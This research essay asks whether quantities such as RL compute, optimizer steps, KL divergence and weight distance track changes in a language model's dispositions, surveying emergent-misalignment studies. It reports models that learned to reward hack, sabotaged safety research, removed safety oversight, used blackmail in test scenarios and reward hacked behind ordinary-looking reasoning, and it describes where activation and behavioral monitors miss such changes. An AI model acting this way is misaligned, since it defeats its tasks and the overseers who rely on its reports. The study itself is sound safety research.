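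The law fitted by Shen and colleagues is a small table of this kind. Doubling RL compute adds about 0.3 times the gain from a tenfold increase, and ten times more pretraining tokens would raise the benefit of each doubling by about half a percentage point. The typical error was about 2 percentage points when they left out one run and predicted it from the others, but nearly 5 points when they left out every run of their largest model, so the predictions become less reliable further from the data.

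Local answers may be enough to assess the worrying version of the ratio argument. Byrnes expects further RLVR to make models less nice than they are now. A developer could test this by running the same RL recipe for different lengths of time on copies of one base model and measuring honesty or reward seeking in each, without having to work out RL's share of the finished model.

The reassuring version of the argument is weaker. It holds that a model will stay mostly human because most of it comes from pretraining, but that share is ambiguous when pretraining and RL interact. Byrnes's inference from the past has a related weakness. Even if a little RL has already produced visible reward-chasing, more RL will produce more of it only if later training has roughly the same effect as earlier training.

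An answer for one base model and set of RL tasks can also go out of date quickly, because developers change both at the same time. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, doubling one dataset in pretraining reversed which format RL favored, even though the two base models had similar outputs before RL. A developer would therefore have to repeat the test for each new base model, with several random seeds.

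## Which measures track changes in disposition

Repeating a behavioral test for every new base model is expensive, so it would be valuable to have a quantity that is cheaper to measure and rises and falls with a model's dispositions. It would have to account for the findings that training runs of the same size can produce models with very different dispositions, and that a tiny amount of training can change dispositions broadly. The evidence for these findings comes mainly from research on emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Most of these experiments use SFT, so their results apply to RL only indirectly.

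### Runs with equal amounts of RL

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic trained models with RL on coding tasks whose tests had loopholes. The models learned to reward hack, or earn the reward without doing the task as intended. They also began to misbehave elsewhere, for example by sabotaging safety research. Researchers use the term inoculation prompting for presenting reward hacking as acceptable in the training prompt. Models trained this way still learned to reward hack, but they didn't become broadly misaligned.

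Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found the same effect in an open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They trained it with GRPO on about 100 coding problems, with five runs for each kind of prompt. They gave each model a misalignment score from 0 to 1, the average of ten measures. Eight are ratings of conversations with an automated auditor, and the other two come from scenarios in which the model could use blackmail or frame a colleague.

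Models that learned to reward hack under the ordinary prompt scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Those with an inoculation prompt scored about the same as models that had never learned to reward hack. The two kinds of run compare as follows:

| Quantity | Ordinary prompt and inoculation prompt |
|---|---|
| Starting model, problems and algorithm | Same |
| Training steps, batch size and learning rate | Same |
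| Wording of the training prompt | Different by design |
| Text of the rollouts | Different, because each model writes its own |
| Upper limit on bits of reward | Same for equal numbers of rollouts |
| FLOP | Similar, but dependent on rollout length |
| KL divergence and weight distance | Not matched |

Step counts therefore couldn't have predicted the difference in misalignment. KL divergence or weight distance might have, since the experiment didn't hold them equal.

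The effect doesn't appear in every model. Jose and Stastny mention an earlier replication that found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting. Reward hacking doesn't always lead to broad misalignment either. Other researchers used RL to teach Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b to reward hack in many different coding environments. Both models also hacked in some unfamiliar environments, but showed essentially no increase on six tests of broader misalignment. Both were capable of becoming broadly misaligned, since they did so after SFT on bad examples.

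In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI made a similar comparison by changing the grader. They compared two copies of a model from the o3-mini family at the same RL step, after training on the same kind of programming tasks. The copy trained with a weak grader was cheating in about 80% of attempts by the end, while the copy trained with a strict grader almost never cheated.

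Both copies scored zero on a test for openly malicious behavior. But the copy with the weak grader became more likely to give confident answers to questions that required tools it didn't have, and to remove safety oversight that stood in the way of its objective. Both tendencies declined in the copy with the strict grader. The tasks and the number of steps were the same, so the difference came from which outputs the grader approved.

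### The same RL after different documents

Before RL, Jose and Stastny also trained copies of the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents (200 million tokens) that described reward hacking as compatible with good behavior. These copies spoke more favorably of reward hacking, even when an interviewer challenged them. They also judged their own reward-hacking outputs more favorably than the original model did.

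After the same RL, however, these copies were more misaligned, with scores from 0.37 to 0.55, above every run without the documents. Nine scores can be divided into groups of four and five in 126 ways, so the probability of this separation by chance is 1/126, or 0.008. The documents had already raised misalignment in the blackmail scenario before RL, but the difference remained when Jose and Stastny left that scenario out.

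A tester relying on the opinions the model stated before RL would have expected the opposite result. A questionnaire can therefore be a misleading measure of disposition, even if the model answers it consistently.

In a further experiment, Jose and Stastny trained the model on about 19,000 documents that described reward hackers as favoring consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results. RL that taught reward hacking then made the model give consequentialist reasons more often, but the same RL did not do this to the original model. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association more easily than they can break one from pretraining. They tested only one model and one RL environment, and a larger or better-designed set of documents might have worked as intended. Still, no one could have predicted these differences from measures of the RL stage alone.

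### Runs with equal amounts of SFT

SFT allows closer matching because the researcher chooses the text. In the study that introduced emergent misalignment, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave dangerous medical advice, lied about facts and praised Nazis in conversations unrelated to code.

They also trained models on the same insecure answers but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. These models didn't become broadly misaligned on the standard questions. The number of answer tokens can't explain the difference, because the answers were identical. The reason for the behavior seems to have mattered more than the behavior itself, as with inoculation prompting.

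Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (*Conditional misalignment*, 2026) later found that the change in the requests had partly hidden the problem. After they trained GPT-4.1 on the same educational examples, it showed almost no misalignment on the standard questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when they framed those questions as preparation for a class. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with or without this framing. GPT-4o trained on the educational examples gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time with the class framing.

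Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) make perhaps the cleanest comparison in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They paired each of 1,000 questions about extreme sports with a dangerous answer and a harmless one. They then fine-tuned four models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, separately on each set of answers, using the same settings and three random seeds. The dangerous answers led to misalignment rates of 7.4% to 26.4%, while the harmless ones led to 0% to 0.46%. Training used the same number of examples and steps in both cases, so neither count could have distinguished the safe models from the unsafe ones.

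### How little training is enough

Betley and colleagues used only 6,000 examples of insecure code. If each had 500 tokens, they would total 3 million tokens, or about one for every 5 million in DeepSeek-V3's pretraining. The change to the weights can also be very simple. Turner and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on bad advice and, as Wang and colleagues describe, used as little as a rank-1 adapter on a single weight matrix. For a matrix with 5,000 rows and 14,000 columns, such an adapter has 5,000 + 14,000 = 19,000 trainable numbers, compared with 14 billion in the model size Turner and colleagues often used.

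In some of Turner and colleagues' models with 14 billion parameters, 40% of answers were misaligned while 99% were coherent. These results, all from SFT, show that a broad change in disposition needs few examples and few trainable parameters, though those parameters may have changed a lot.

Wang and colleagues produced emergent misalignment with RL as well. They trained o3-mini to answer questions about health, law and car maintenance, and to write code, with a second model as the grader. When the grader rewarded wrong answers or insecure code, o3-mini became misaligned on unrelated questions. In its written reasoning, it sometimes took on another persona, such as a "bad boy".

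RL produced broad misalignment even though a score contains far less information than a full set of example answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that broad misalignment is therefore easy to specify, perhaps because the model already has a representation of it. This supports the reader who told Byrnes that changing a model's goals might take very little information. But most of these runs continued until the model had nearly maximized its reward, so they are evidence that a few bits of information can be enough, not that a few steps of RL can be.

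RL caused much more misalignment in a version of o3-mini without safety training than in the ordinary version. SFT on bad advice showed no such pattern in GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues suspect that the initial model matters more in RL because it generates the text it is trained on.

A small amount of training can also reverse the change. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-4o on secure code after insecure code had made it misaligned. After 35 steps with four examples each, the rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. Fine-tuning on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, lowered the rate to 0.5% in the same number of steps.

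Steps, tokens and FLOP all increased during the repair, while the disposition moved back toward where it began, so a measure that can only increase cannot track this change. The return may not be complete, though. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions, but when asked to answer in the form of code, it gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times as often.

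### How to measure movement along a trait

A more promising approach measures whether training has moved the model toward a particular trait. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, introduced directions of this kind to monitor and predict how fine-tuning changes a model's character. Nghiem and colleagues use a similar method. For each trait, they write system prompts that encourage it and others that discourage it, then record the model's activations on the same questions under both. The trait direction is

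d = (h⁺ − h⁻) / ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖

where h⁺ and h⁻ are the average activations with the encouraging and discouraging prompts. Dividing by the length of the difference gives d a length of 1. The movement along the trait during training is then

Δs = (h_after − h_before) · d

Here h_before and h_after are the average activations on a fixed set of neutral prompts. Suppose the activations have two entries, and that h⁺ for honesty is (3, 1) and h⁻ is (1, 1), so the direction is (1, 0). If training moves the average on neutral prompts from (2.0, 1.0) to (1.4, 1.8), the total movement is 1.0, but the movement along honesty is −0.6. Unlike KL divergence or weight distance, this measure has a sign, and the negative sign here shows that the model has become less honest.

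Wang and colleagues looked for directions without choosing the traits in advance. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many separate features. Of the 2.1 million features, the one they call the "toxic persona" had the strongest effect on misalignment. Increasing it made GPT-4o misaligned, and reducing it made misaligned versions behave better.

The change in this one feature also perfectly separated the aligned from the misaligned models in the SFT experiments on bad advice and insecure code. In some cases the feature became more active before behavior changed. When 5% of the training examples were bad, it was already noticeably more active, but the model gave no misaligned answers on the test. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code.

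### Several measures on the same models

Nghiem and colleagues provide the most useful comparison because they tested several measures on the same fine-tuned models. They fitted a predictor for each measure on four datasets and tested it on three others, using 468 checkpoints in all. They called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned, and 217 exceeded that threshold. All of the models were trained with supervised fine-tuning using adapters.

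| Measure | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Movement along seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Movement along one "evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Size of the weight change in each layer | 17.1% | 10.8% |
| Total movement of the activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |
| Total size of the weight change | 50.2% | 16.7% |

Total weight distance missed half the dangerous checkpoints. Per-layer distance did much better, which suggests that where the weights change matters more than how far they move overall. The persona vector flagged nearly all the dangerous checkpoints, but also a quarter of the safe ones.

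The seven traits were honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. The choice of traits matters, since seven unrelated concepts, such as humor and formality, missed 36.9% of the dangerous checkpoints, and random directions missed 43.9%. The type of predictor also matters. With a simple linear predictor, the seven traits missed 16.6% and wrongly flagged 21.1%.

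These measures track a model's present state better than they predict its future. In 24 runs that became dangerous, the seven-trait monitor first raised an alarm at the same checkpoint as the behavioral test in 16, earlier in four and later in four. It works best on models like those used to fit it. Without refitting, it missed every dangerous checkpoint of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and after refitting it still missed 16.4%. It also failed on runs that started from an already misaligned model. Nghiem and colleagues leave open whether it would work for RL.

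Training loss may be more informative within a single fine-tuning task. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules on one narrow dataset and found no strong run that reached a similar or lower loss while staying better aligned overall. A model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning could also partly predict its alignment scores afterward.

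Nghiem and colleagues did not include KL divergence, the best-known predictor of forgetting, in their comparison. The nearest evidence comes from Dubiński and colleagues, who fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B on sets of false answers that ranged from the model's own writing to text it would be unlikely to produce. The less likely the text, the more misaligned the models became under prompts that resembled the training prompt.

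After training on false answers it had written itself, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time under the original training prompt, compared with 21.6% after training on false answers written by another model. RL trains on the model's own outputs, which is some reason to expect it to change dispositions less than SFT on another model's text. But all of these runs used SFT, and on-policy training didn't help Qwen3-32B in a related experiment.

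### Where a single direction fails

Two models can move equally far along the main direction of change and still behave differently. Nghiem and colleagues combined their seven traits into the single direction that explained most of the variation between runs. Two versions of a Llama model moved almost exactly the same distance along it, but one gave 4.0% misaligned answers and the other 29.2%. The full set of seven traits showed the difference.

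A direction from one kind of training may also not apply to another. Earlier work found that models with emergent misalignment from different datasets shared nearly the same direction. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) finds that this holds for datasets of advice and general conversation, but that directions from code datasets are often unrelated or even opposed to the directions from those datasets. It reports that removing the insecure-code direction from an Olmo model trained on bad medical advice made the model more misaligned, while removing the direction found in the medical model made it less misaligned.

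The same problem affects Wang and colleagues' features. Increasing the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts, but didn't make it less accurate about facts or more deceptive about tools. A measure based on that feature could miss a model that had become politely dishonest.

### Testing behavior directly

Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, consider the choice between behavior and cheaper proxies in a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They ask when a modified model has changed enough to count as a new one under the AI Act. One of their direct measures gives the original and modified models a score on each of several capabilities, and adds up the differences:

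d = |C₁ − C₁′| + |C₂ − C₂′| + …

The other compares the two models' answers to individual questions. It corrects for the fact that two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right:

κ = (agreement observed − agreement expected) / (1 − agreement expected)

For example, suppose both models get 90% of 1,000 four-option questions right, and the modified model answers ten of them differently from the original. The expected agreement is 0.9² + 0.1²/3 = 0.813, so κ = (0.99 − 0.813)/(1 − 0.813), or about 0.95. κ is the same whether the ten questions are about geography or about whether to deceive a user.

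Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the capability scores because they capture broad changes and depend less on the choice of benchmark. But they acknowledge that a model's propensities, and therefore its risk, can change while its capabilities stay the same, and they leave a propensity version of the scores for future work. For instance, the copy of o3-mini with the weak grader could have had the same capability profile as the other copy and still been more willing to sabotage oversight.

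Their proposed proxies include compute, money, the amount and variety of data, the size of the update and the number of parameters changed. They don't assume that any of these works, so their approach is more cautious than the Commission's one-third rule for compute. They suggest that researchers vary each proxy systematically for one training method, measure the change in capabilities, and set a threshold only if the proxy predicts that change well. Nghiem and colleagues did something similar for misalignment, and total weight distance would have failed as a proxy.

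Direct testing is the most relevant evidence, but it covers only the situations tested. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and harmless conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, the model gave at most 0.4% misaligned answers to the standard questions. When they asked it to format its answers as code, the rate was 25.0%. With only 20% insecure code in the mix, the rate for code-formatted answers was still 22.3%.

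A tester who knows what the model trained on can test it on similar prompts. RL makes this harder because the model writes much of its own training text, and nobody reads most of it. Measures based on activations may help, since they can change before standard test results do, but the tester still has to choose which trait or prompts to examine.

### Readable reasoning as evidence

Byrnes treats readable reasoning as a sign that RL has so far had much less influence than imitation. He thinks RLVR does nothing to keep reasoning readable, so he expects long RL to make it less readable. Frontier models have some odd habits in their written reasoning, but most of it is still understandable. Readability can be checked without access to the weights.

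His premise doesn't hold for every run. A KL penalty discourages the model from moving away from the base policy's language, even if the reward ignores the reasoning. One reader pointed out that human language may also be an efficient way to work through many problems. If so, RL would put little pressure on the model to replace it.

Another reader objected that readable text can conceal a large change in how the model chooses what to do. Mathematicians often reach an idea in ways they can't put into words, then write it down in familiar terms. A model's reasoning could likewise stay readable while leaving out important steps or using ordinary words in new ways. Byrnes agreed that the text could stay readable if RL added some new ways of thinking, but argued that it couldn't if RL transformed the model completely. He gave the example of a teenager in her first number theory class, who couldn't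 make sense of the notes she would write after many years of advanced study.

That reply is reasonable for capabilities, but a disposition can change without any new concepts. The misaligned o3-mini described its "bad boy" persona in plain English. This helped the researchers discover the change, but it didn't mean the change was small.

Readable reasoning can also omit what the model is doing. In an attempt to reproduce Anthropic's study with open models, a stronger KL penalty made a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model more likely to reward hack while its written reasoning described an ordinary solution. The penalty may have kept the text humanlike without preventing dishonest behavior. A reader removed the reasoning from one of the released models and found that it still reward hacked in all 20 samples.

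Byrnes's sign is therefore better evidence about the style of a model's reasoning than about its aims. Reasoning that became unreadable would suggest that RL had changed the model a great deal, but RL could also greatly change a model's disposition while its reasoning stayed readable.

### The measures compared

The table lists what each measure is known to predict, which is often something other than disposition.

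| Measure | What it predicts | Evidence | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Cost and, within one recipe, gains in capability | Shen and colleagues' law for chess models | More training returned Wang and colleagues' misaligned GPT-4o almost to normal |
| Rollouts | How widely the model searches for a success | The upper bound for best-of-n sampling | Groups that all pass give no reward gradient |
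| Tokens trained on | Little about disposition unless the content is known | More insecure code in the mix raised misalignment under coding prompts | The same insecure answers had different effects when the requests changed |
| Optimizer steps | Roughly, net weight distance within one run | The nearly straight path of the weights in RL | Weak and strict graders gave different dispositions at the same step |
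| Weight distance | Misalignment to some extent, if measured layer by layer | Nghiem and colleagues missed 17.1% of dangerous checkpoints | The total distance missed 50.2% |
| KL divergence | Forgetting, in some settings | Shenfeld and colleagues' small image classifier | The correlation with forgetting was sometimes negative for Padmanabhan and colleagues |
| Bits of reward | The most a model can learn from the scores about which outputs succeed | Small adapters have enough capacity for RL | Random rewards made Qwen write code far more often |
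| Compute-equivalent gain | How much pretraining would give the same improvement | Epoch AI's estimates for reasoning models | Extra pretraining doesn't steadily increase honesty, so honesty has no such factor |
| One trait direction | Misalignment after SFT similar to that used to find it | The persona vector missed only 3.7% of dangerous checkpoints | Removing the insecure-code direction made a medical model worse in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* |
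| Several trait directions | Current misalignment in models like those used for fitting | Nghiem and colleagues missed 1.8% and wrongly flagged 2.0% | Without refitting, the monitor missed every dangerous checkpoint of a larger Qwen model |
| Stated opinions | What the model will say about a subject | Synthetic documents made a model approve of reward hacking | The same model became more misaligned after RL in Jose and Stastny's experiment |
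| Readable reasoning | Whether the model still reasons in human language | Most frontier reasoning remains understandable | An Olmo model reward hacked behind ordinary-looking reasoning |
| Behavioral tests | Behavior in situations like those tested | The tests distinguished o3-mini's weak and strict graders | Dubiński and colleagues' GPT-4o passed standard tests but failed when asked to answer as code |
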